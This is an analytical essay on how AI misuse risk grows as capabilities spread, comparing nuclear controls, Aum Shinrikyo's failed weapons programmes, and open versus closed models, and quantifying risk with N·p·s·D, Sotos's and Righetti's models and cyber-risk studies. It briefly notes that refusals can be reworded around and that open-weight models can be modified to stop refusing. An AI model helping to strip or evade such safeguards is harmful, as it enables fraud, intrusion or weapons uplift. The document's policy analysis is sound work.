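# AI misuse by many people compared with rare access to weapons: how the threat changes as capabilities spread

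## Why some weapons stay rare and AI tools spread

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to defraud people, break into computers, or help make a weapon. States have long experience with dangerous technologies that few can obtain. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which nine governments have, and much of the effort to control them goes into keeping that number from growing. AI is more widely available because companies sell capable models to the public and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection, Chan puts the price at several hundred dollars for models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone estimating the danger of AI misuse therefore has to consider a very large number of people, nearly all of them harmless, rather than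 a few governments.

The contrast between weapons that stay rare and tools that spread predates today's AI. In the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In a passage reproduced on a University of Washington course page, he predicted that individuals and small groups would be able to abuse these technologies because doing so would not require large facilities or rare raw materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought that knowledge alone would be enough to make it possible. Whether it is enough remains in dispute, and the answer varies greatly by weapon.

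### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack what, by what means, how often and with what damage. Security specialists write one before deciding what to defend, because "the risk from AI" is too vague to argue about.

A potential misuser is anyone who has access to a capability and could use it to cause harm, whether or not they want to. A chatbot with a hundred million users therefore has about a hundred million potential misusers, but nearly all of them have no motive to cause harm. What the rest can do depends on their tools, materials, skill, and helpers. The threat also depends on how many attempts they make, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage it does if it succeeds. A fraudster may make thousands of attempts in a day, while a terrorist group may make one or two in its existence.

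AI can change any of these without changing the others. A model that writes more convincing phishing messages, the fake emails that trick people into handing over passwords, raises the success rate of existing criminals. A model that coached a beginner through dangerous laboratory work would increase the number of people with the means to cause harm. Both effects count as uplift, the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI rather than other available help such as libraries and search engines.

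Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation to a US-China dialogue on AI, proposes a somewhat different breakdown in a reply to Chan. Qi lists how much AI adds to the actor's starting skill, the speed and scale that automation allows, the difficulty of tracing an attack to its author, the link between AI and sensitive fields such as biology, and weak regulation in those fields. In Qi's account, the serious danger comes from combinations of these factors, so AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is also poor and materials cross borders easily. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of threat models that cover the software but not the place where someone would use it.

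### What keeps people from a weapon

An access barrier is anything that keeps a person from a harmful capability. The most obvious one is the need for materials. Someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works still cannot build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The need for equipment is also a barrier, but some machines are much harder to get and hide than others. A uranium enrichment plant is an industrial site, while a laboratory can fit in a room and a computer in a bag.

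Tacit knowledge is practical skill, such as a surgeon's or a baker's, that is learned by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. People usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it, which slows the spread of a capability even after the instructions are public.

Money buys materials, equipment and staff, so it can partly make up for a lack of other resources. Organisation is harder to buy. A large project needs people who divide the work, keep it secret and correct each other's mistakes, but secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Someone working alone has no accomplices who might betray the plan, but needs every skill the project requires. Laws make the whole project harder, because police can act against preparations as well as attacks, and sellers of dangerous goods have to ask who is buying.

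An attacker must get past every barrier that applies, so one high barrier can protect everybody, and lowering a different one may change very little. How much AI adds to the threat depends on whether it lowers the barrier that was holding people back.

### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The rest belong to Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and no private group has ever had one.

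Nuclear weapons stay rare mainly because few states have much fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from IPFM, an international panel of independent experts, reports a world total of about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025: 1,240 of highly enriched uranium and 570 of separated plutonium. States without nuclear weapons had only about 4 tonnes of the uranium and 47 of the plutonium. Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of that plutonium and kept most of it in France and Britain.

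It is hard to make new fissile material unnoticed. Kristensen and Korda's yearbook chapter lists 23 significant enrichment plants worldwide, in 14 states. It also lists ten states with plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, though Britain has closed its own. The lists are probably incomplete, since North Korea appears to run at least one more enrichment plant, but governments can watch a technology with so few known production sites.

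The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspects nuclear material. By its own count, it had agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025. (Nuclear specialists call these arrangements safeguards, a word that means something else for AI models.) The agency sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to detect in time if anyone diverts that much between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the chosen figure strongly affects how often they must visit. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

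The inspection system has large gaps. Nearly all the highly enriched uranium in nuclear-armed states is outside inspection, as IPFM notes, so its security depends on the owners' guards and records. Inspectors also need permission to enter. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was, according to a confidential IAEA document quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, was also still unaccounted for. In May 2025 the agency had put that stock at 408.6 kilograms.

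This is a serious failure of control, and diplomats can name the country and city and give the weight to the nearest hundred grams. No comparable record exists for copies of a downloaded AI model.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Most of what outsiders know about private groups and weapons of mass destruction comes from a handful of cases, of which Aum Shinrikyo is the best documented. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and became an apocalyptic cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted the end of the world and later decided to hasten it. Years afterwards, a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed leading members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reports the results, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses the same research to describe the cult's biological weapons programme.

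On paper, the Aum Shinrikyo cult had almost everything it needed to build unconventional weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It had a motive and was willing to spend millions of dollars on these weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Yet its pursuit of a nuclear weapon got no further than buying land in Australia, where members planned to prospect for uranium.

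In 1990 the cult tried botulinum toxin, a potent bacterial poison. It sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The liquid had no effect on laboratory mice, and a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms. In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it released it from the roof of its own building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell, but as far as anyone knows, the anthrax harmed no one. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

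Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. A dangerous strain would probably not have been enough, because the cult would still have had trouble growing the bacteria, protecting its own members and spreading the agent. The virologist was not a microbiologist and lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person can make a chemical agent by following the recipe.

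Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme killed thirteen people on 20 March 1995, when members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives more than 5,500 injured, while a newspaper column that Wittes (2011) quotes in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* gives 6,252. The attack was crude for a group with such resources, although the Danzig study concludes that the cult's chemical programme was more capable than the result in Tokyo suggests.

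Organisation and law both affected Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme. According to the study's main findings, which Wittes reprints, a small group of leaders did the key work themselves, which kept it secret but excluded people with useful skills. Asahara's authority also put resources in the hands of some people who made bad judgments. Japanese law at the time did not specifically ban the manufacture of poison gas, so the police could not prosecute on the evidence they had. Yet even very light policing had a large effect. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult thought a raid was starting and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, apparently for fear that its orders could be traced.

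It is hard to generalise from one bizarre cult. Bleek counts only two known private attempts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the letters posted to American media and politicians in 2001. Much of Aum's trouble came from bungling that a more careful group might avoid. The Danzig study also warns against taking comfort from the failures, since Aum kept trying and its successes came with or after serious failures. The case shows that money, a motive and some scientific training are not enough to produce a biological weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about what a group with the right microbiologist could do.

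### Six means of harm compared

The table compares nuclear weapons and Aum's two kinds of weapon with more ordinary means of causing harm. The harm column gives rough ranges for a single act, and the range for pathogens is close to guesswork because nobody has carried out such an attack. A chokepoint is a step that many attackers must pass through and that a few institutions can watch or close.

| Means | Who can obtain it | Main barrier | Plausible harm of one act | Chokepoint |
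|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Nine states | Fissile material | Tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, stocks of material |
| Chemical agent | States; a rich group with trained chemists | Ingredients, safe production, dispersal | A few deaths to thousands of casualties | Sellers of the ingredients |
| Engineered pathogen | State programmes; perhaps a few specialists | Tacit knowledge | Anything from no effect to a pandemic | Companies that make DNA to order, collections of microbes |
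| Firearm | Much of the public in some countries, few people in others | Law | One death to several dozen | Licensed dealers |
| Computer intrusion | Anyone with a computer and the skill, or the money to hire it | Skill | One stolen account to a stopped hospital or power company | Software makers that repair flaws, operators of large networks |
| AI-made fraud | Almost anyone online | Very little | One person's savings, sometimes millions from a company | Banks, payment firms, telephone and messaging services |

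In most of the table, harm per act falls as access widens, but the engineered pathogen is an exception. Its worst case is at least as bad as a nuclear weapon's, and the main barrier to making one is skill, not a rare metal that inspectors could measure. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to Chan's collection, adds that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier, and that efforts to verify the treaty against biological weapons have made little progress. He sees some promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools, an attempt to create a chokepoint that does not exist naturally.

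The firearms row shows that a barrier can be entirely man-made. Guns are old technology and cheap to manufacture, yet gun ownership varies hugely between countries, mostly because of their laws.

### Closed and open-weight models

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, by sending a question to the company's computers and getting an answer back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own or rented machines, and modify it.

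Safeguards are measures that make a model or service refuse, detect or block harmful use, and the two kinds of release allow different ones. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that checks questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns across an account's history, require proof of identity, and ban people. All of these safeguards can fail, and users regularly find wordings that get past a refusal, but the company can see that this has happened and fix the fault for everyone at once.

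The developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and test the result. After release, other people can alter the model until it no longer refuses, and the developer cannot see what they ask or recall the model. Pan and Cheng (2025) wrote *Unleashing AI for Peace* after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was cheap to train and run. In their view, detection of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes had "gone out the window", along with any hope of enforcing limits on what the model would answer.

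That is true of people who run a model at home, but somewhat overstated for everyone else. The largest open-weight models need costly hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers if it wants to or has to. A determined attacker will choose a host that doesn't monitor customers, or buy the hardware. Releasing weights still gives up enough control that it is one of the most contested decisions in AI policy.

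### AI as a tool and AI as an adviser

Chan lists ways AI could help private groups do harm, from phishing and faked videos to biological and chemical weapons. These harms differ in how much work the attacker must still do after getting the model's output.

In fraud and computer intrusion, AI can do the harm directly. The model writes the message that deceives the victim, or finds the flaw in a program and writes the code that exploits it. AI supplies the skill and labour that were the barrier to these crimes. Everything happens on computers, and trying again takes almost no time or money. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, searching for security holes in parallel.

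AI can advise someone on making a physical weapon, but a person still has to obtain the materials, handle them without being killed, and deliver the weapon. Pan and Cheng cite OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, which attributed the risk to the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and make it understandable to non-experts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, goes further in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He worries most about biology and thinks unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI help.

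Aum is a useful test of that worry. Some of its errors came from poor information or judgement. It made tonnes of liquid without good evidence that the liquid was dangerous, and a competent adviser would have told its members so. Its members also lacked practical skill, and it is less clear that text on a screen can fix that. An AI adviser that answers follow-up questions and looks at photographs of a failed experiment conveys more than a manual does, so it may teach some skills that people previously had to learn through practice. Experiments with novices are needed to measure how much. Some weapons also require materials that an adviser cannot supply, such as plutonium.

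Some cases fall in between. Another of Chan's examples is a cheap drone that uses AI to find and strike a target by itself, but the attacker still has to buy the drone and whatever it carries.

### The case against treating AI like nuclear technology

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an international AI body, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on that scale. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers on technology and defence, reject the comparison with nuclear control in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

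Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. The most important strategic use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful almost everywhere and is not in itself a weapon, so tight control would sacrifice far more benefits. On the fear that AI will teach people to build weapons of mass destruction, they reply that it is uncertain whether the danger is real, and that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier for countries to acquire, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. The comparison with degrees is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and produces one expert, whom colleagues know, while a downloaded model is available at once to everybody who wants it, including people no university would have kept.

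Their central argument concerns excludability, or how far someone can keep others from a resource. They describe nuclear control as essentially an export cartel, which works because outsiders cannot get plutonium and enriched uranium except from its members. AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, and their supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while NVIDIA dominates design. But smugglers have brought many of NVIDIA's best chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of fewer chips. Trained models are software, which people can copy without limit and companies want to sell widely.

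Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because having even an old and simple one changes a state's position in the world. AI gives advantage by degrees, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop states from crossing. They say a future superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they regard the concept as unproven. They prefer to model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

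The AI Frontiers article's argument about excludability is largely right for models that already exist as public files, which cover most of what an ordinary criminal needs. The argument is less decisive for making new frontier models, because chips are still a real constraint and, as the article acknowledges, export controls give the controlling country a window before competitors catch up. The article contrasts this window with locking a technology down completely, but nuclear inspection doesn't do that either. Its stated aim is to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond. Nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a capability from reaching more actors, has always been partly a way of buying time.

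The nuclear comparison also holds for controls on physical materials. If AI makes weapons knowledge common, controls on fissile material, dangerous chemicals and made-to-order DNA will have to stop more of the people who try to build weapons. Inspectors and sellers can still count these materials.

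## How risk changes with the number of people who have the means

The expected harm from a dangerous capability in a year is roughly N·p·s·D, where N is the number of people with access to it, p is the chance that any one of them tries to use it that year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from one success. If 10,000 people have access, 1 in 100 tries, 1 attempt in 10 succeeds and each success costs $50,000, then ten attacks succeed in an average year and the loss is $500,000. For criminals who try many times a year, p is instead the average number of attempts per person, which automation can raise far above 1.

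For a catastrophe, people mostly want to know the chance that it happens at all. Each person has a chance ps of causing it this year. If all N people act independently, the chance that nobody causes it is (1 − ps)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ps)^N. When ps is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Nps), where e is about 2.718 and Nps is the expected number of successes.

| People with access | Yearly chance of at least one success if ps is 1 in a million | The same if ps is 1 in 100 million |
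|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | Practically 100% | 63% |

When the expected number of successful attacks is well below one, ten times as many people means about ten times the chance of at least one success. Once the expected number is well above one, at least one success is nearly certain, but expected harm keeps rising because more attacks succeed. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, a thousand people would probably go several centuries without a success. Ten million would average ten a year, even though each person is no more dangerous.

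The risk in the table also depends heavily on ps. With ten million people, a hundredfold increase in ps raises the risk from about one in ten a year to near certainty. Even the lower risk compounds to 63 per cent over a decade. For the worst weapons, nobody can measure ps precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. *Going Viral*, from CTC at West Point, reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons.

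### Frequent small harm and rare large harm

If criminals commit a million frauds a year and each costs the victim $1,000, the total loss is $1 billion a year. A 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion also gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but an insurer would treat the two risks very differently.

If the million frauds are independent and take $1,000 each, their yearly number varies by chance by about the square root of a million. That is 1,000 frauds, or $1 million, which is 0.1% of the total. Real fraud varies more because criminals change their methods, but last year's loss is still a good guide to next year's. An insurer with 100 million customers could charge each $10, plus a share of its costs, and expect to pay every claim. Banks can also learn from frauds, since they see thousands of examples of what worked and can check whether a new defence reduces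 the number.

The insurer of the disaster would collect $1 billion a year and pay nothing in 99 years out of 100. After ten years without a disaster, it would have $10 billion to cover a claim of $100 billion. It could solve this by pooling hundreds of unrelated disasters, but only if that many existed. It would also struggle to set the price, because fifty years without a disaster would be consistent with premiums that differ by a factor of forty. Such a record is very likely if the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, quite likely if it is 1 per cent, and still possible, at about one in eight, if it is 4 per cent.

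Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, argue that past statistics cannot give reliable estimates of most extreme technological risks, from biotechnology to cyber-risks. Engineers therefore model the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. For nuclear plants, the losses predicted by this method are well below those recorded. In a database of 99 nuclear events that each cost more than $50,000, Sornette and his co-authors found that losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which means that the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of about five each time the loss grows tenfold. With an exponent below 1, the average loss never stabilizes as data accumulate, because sooner or later a new event exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

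*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies the same kind of law to terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, using an exponent of about 0.5 from earlier studies. An attack that kills ten times as many people is then about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the step below, so nearly all the expected harm lies in attacks larger than any that have happened. The paper calls this calculation "naive power law extrapolation", and the caution is justified. Its worked example places Aum Shinrikyo among attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if the injured count, but the calculation is about deaths.

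### When later users differ from the first ones

The table above gives everyone the same ps, which is unrealistic. The first people to have a capability are often specialists, and those who follow tend to be less skilled and less interested. To account for this, one can calculate Nps for each group and add the results. A thousand specialists with a ps of one in a million contribute as much risk as a million members of the public with a ps of one in a billion. If ps falls fast enough as access widens, the newcomers add little to the total risk.

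Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantifies this for one narrow threat, an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The estimates draw on past cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events. The last row of the table is the product of the three above it and doesn't account for people whom the police or others would stop.

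| | PhDs in laboratory biology | People with a science or engineering degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly attempts per million people who could | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The 200 million others outnumber the biologists by more than a thousand to one but make less than a quarter as many attempts. Righetti estimates the overall chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15 per cent per year. Divided among all 220 million people, that is about seven in a trillion per person per year, far below the figures in either column of the first table.

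Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. In this scenario the graduates become the largest source of attempts, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. All these numbers rest heavily on judgement, but they show where the reassuring assumption that s falls as N grows could fail. That assumption depends on the skill being hard to acquire, and a good AI tutor might make it easier.

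Multiplying averages can also mislead when ability and desire are related. Suppose that one person in a thousand can carry out an attack and one in a thousand wants to. If ability and desire are unrelated, one person in a million has both. But if the people who want to attack set out to learn how, and succeed, as many as one in a thousand could have both. The need for years of training probably keeps the overlap small, partly because colleagues might notice something wrong. They have much less chance to notice when someone can acquire the capability in an afternoon.

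### Attempts that depend on each other

The formula for at least one success also assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Ten million people with an average ps of one in a million, acting independently, would produce about ten successes a year, and almost certainly at least one. Now suppose they all rely on the same software flaw. In nine years out of ten the flaw is closed and nobody succeeds, and in the remaining year it is open and a hundred people do. The average is still ten a year, but the chance of at least one success in a given year falls to 10 per cent.

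Attackers' decisions and chances of success are linked. A tool that one skilled person posts online can give thousands of others the same ability, which raises s for all of them at once. A widely reported success shows other people that the method works and may persuade them to copy it, which raises p. But when a software maker repairs a flaw, s falls to nearly zero against everyone who installs the repair, however many people were exploiting the flaw. A large number of attackers is therefore less alarming when they all use one method that somebody can block.

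Victims are linked too. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of cyber insurance, suggests that cyber losses may follow a power law because companies and governments share technologies and suppliers. One of its examples is an update from the security company CrowdStrike that hit many organisations at once. Another is WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files for ransom and interrupted energy and food supply chains. If an insurer's million customers all run the same program and it fails, the insurer has something like a single very large customer. The million small frauds were insurable only because they were separate. If one flaw in a payment system let criminals take $1,000 from each of a million people in a night, the result would be a $1 billion disaster.

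### Sotos's model of how long civilisation lasts

What happens if the first success is also the last, because it ends civilisation? Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked this out while looking for a reason why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, uses two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

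C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

This is the earlier formula with E in place of N and P in place of ps, extended over y years. Setting C(y) to one half gives the median survival time, about 0.7/(E·P) years. The mean survival time is always below 1/(E·P) years.

Sotos puts E, the number of people with the means to end civilization, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival time of at least 1,000 years, P, the yearly chance that each of them uses those means, must be no more than 0.035 per cent. Biotechnology could make E far larger. To estimate how much, Sotos searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 585,004 papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. They had about 1.56 million authors, of whom roughly 180,000 had written five or more. If a few new discoveries raised E to just 10,000, and P were one in ten million,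 the median survival time would be 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance that civilization ended within the first ten. If all 180,000 of the regular authors had the means, the median would fall to about 39 years at the same P.

In another of Sotos's scenarios, hospitals around the world employ a million people to engineer viruses as cancer treatments. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would then require P to be below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible "given human nature". Growth in E increases the risk further. If E rises by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

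The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are weak. E should count only people who can both make and deliver such a weapon. Writing five papers on genetic techniques is poor evidence of that, and Sotos says the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms is "certainly far smaller". P is purely an assumption, though not an extreme one compared with Righetti's estimate. Sotos's one in ten million equals 0.1 attempts a year per million capable people, while Righetti estimates 0.3 per million capable biologists. The two differ mainly in what follows an attempt. In Sotos's model, the technology never fails and one use ends civilisation. Righetti gives an attack a 20 per cent chance of growing into an epidemic, which might then kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Civilisation would survive such an epidemic, though it would be among the worst disasters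 in modern history.

Sotos also claims that a spread of values of P around the same mean would only shorten survival. This is right if some people are more dangerous than others and the mean is known. Someone who learns the technique in order to use it has a P of 1, and a single such person is enough. But if the same P applies to everyone and its value is uncertain, the uncertainty raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million or practically zero. With 180,000 capable people, the chance of surviving a century is 58 per cent, whereas using the average P gives 41 per cent. The average gives a lower figure because it leaves out the possibility that P is so low that the danger hardly exists.

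Sotos accepts that good countermeasures would reduce E but expects them to lag. There may be many possible attacks, each needing its own remedy, and defenders would have to detect the attack, develop the remedy, and make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. This is a serious argument for any one outbreak, but it is less convincing over the centuries the model covers, because E and P are unlikely to stay constant for that long.

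### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sotos gives every capable actor the same P. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead ask which kind of actor is the most likely source of a biological attack: amateur "biohackers", disgruntled postdocs or bad governments. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps, from intention to release. The chance of completing a step depends on the actor's "power", roughly its resources and ability. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for weak actors, rising steeply in the middle and levelling off near 1 for strong ones. The number of actors at each level of power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

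If an actor of power x passes one step with probability q(x), it passes k equally hard steps with probability q(x)^k. The number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−a), where a larger a means that strong actors are rarer. The share of the danger from actors of power x is therefore proportional to x^(−a) · q(x)^k. Weak actors are more numerous, but each added step reduces their chance of success by a larger factor than it does for strong actors.

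Some invented numbers show how strongly the result depends on the length of the chain. Suppose there are a million hobbyists who pass each step 5 per cent of the time, 10,000 postdocs who pass 30 per cent of the time, and ten governments that pass 95 per cent of the time. If each of them made one attempt, the expected successes would be:

| Steps in the chain | Hobbyists | Postdocs | Governments |
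|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0008 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 900 | 9.0 |

Sandberg and Nelson found that when causing harm takes a long chain of steps, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits actors the most.

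AI could raise the risk by making steps easier, even if it removes none of them completely. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply the risk chain to ESM3, a protein-design AI model with a freely downloadable version. In their own subjective judgement, it could make four of the seven steps easier. In the invented example, raising the hobbyists' chance from 5 to 50 per cent at four of seven steps would multiply their expected successes by 10,000, to about 8, slightly more than the governments' 7. But that assumed improvement is huge, and Qureshi and colleagues did not measure how much easier the steps become. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

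One very hard step would undo most of this effect. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that predicting how a truly new organism will spread outside the laboratory is such a step, because it requires long and costly testing that only a well-resourced programme could afford.

The risk-chain model also reduces everything about an actor to one number. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and people but lacked the right kind of microbiologist, so it would have scored high on some steps and close to zero on others. The model also describes capability much better than motive. A government may be able to complete every step and still have strong reasons not to start, including fear of retaliation and of infecting its own people. Even so, the result is a reason not to focus only on the large number of individuals who might attack. Cassidy Nelson, who co-developed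 the model, has since written with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that AI companies concentrate too much on a lone "virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Al Mauroni quotes the passage in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Nine models of AI-assisted computer attacks

Computer crime offers more data than bioterrorism, so it is a better place to try the N·p·s·D approach in detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, covering attackers from amateurs who send phishing emails to a leading state's spies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack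 into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that an attacker must pass every step.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. They considered two levels of ability, that of the best AI of October 2025 and that of an AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

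AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most in amateur phishing. It lowered the loss in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, where small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large overall decrease. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers in these two cases, but Murray and colleagues also point to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values and pulled the average down.

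The researchers divided each change in risk among the four factors to find out which mattered most. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is its logarithm as a fraction of the total. If AI doubled the number of attackers, left attempts per attacker unchanged, made success 1.5 times as likely and raised damage by a fifth, risk would rise 3.6-fold, and the extra attackers would account for 54 per cent of the change. No factor dominated across the nine models, and one that drove the increase in one model was often unimportant in another. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which is surprising given how easily software can repeat an attack. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract more police attention, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to make them. I would not read much into that ranking until human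 experts have estimated the other eight scenarios.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, with good reason. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The models also leave out any response by defenders and assume that no safeguard stops the attackers from using the AI. The estimates are also weak on rare, enormous losses, because the researchers asked for ranges around an average and did not model the extremes separately. They suggest that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed some amount, which would distinguish a million small frauds from a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

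## Whether someone among the many will choose mass destruction

Nobody knows how many people would use a weapon that could kill millions, because so few have ever had the chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the exact number may not matter much, because somebody would use such a weapon if it became easy enough to make.

### Easy nukes

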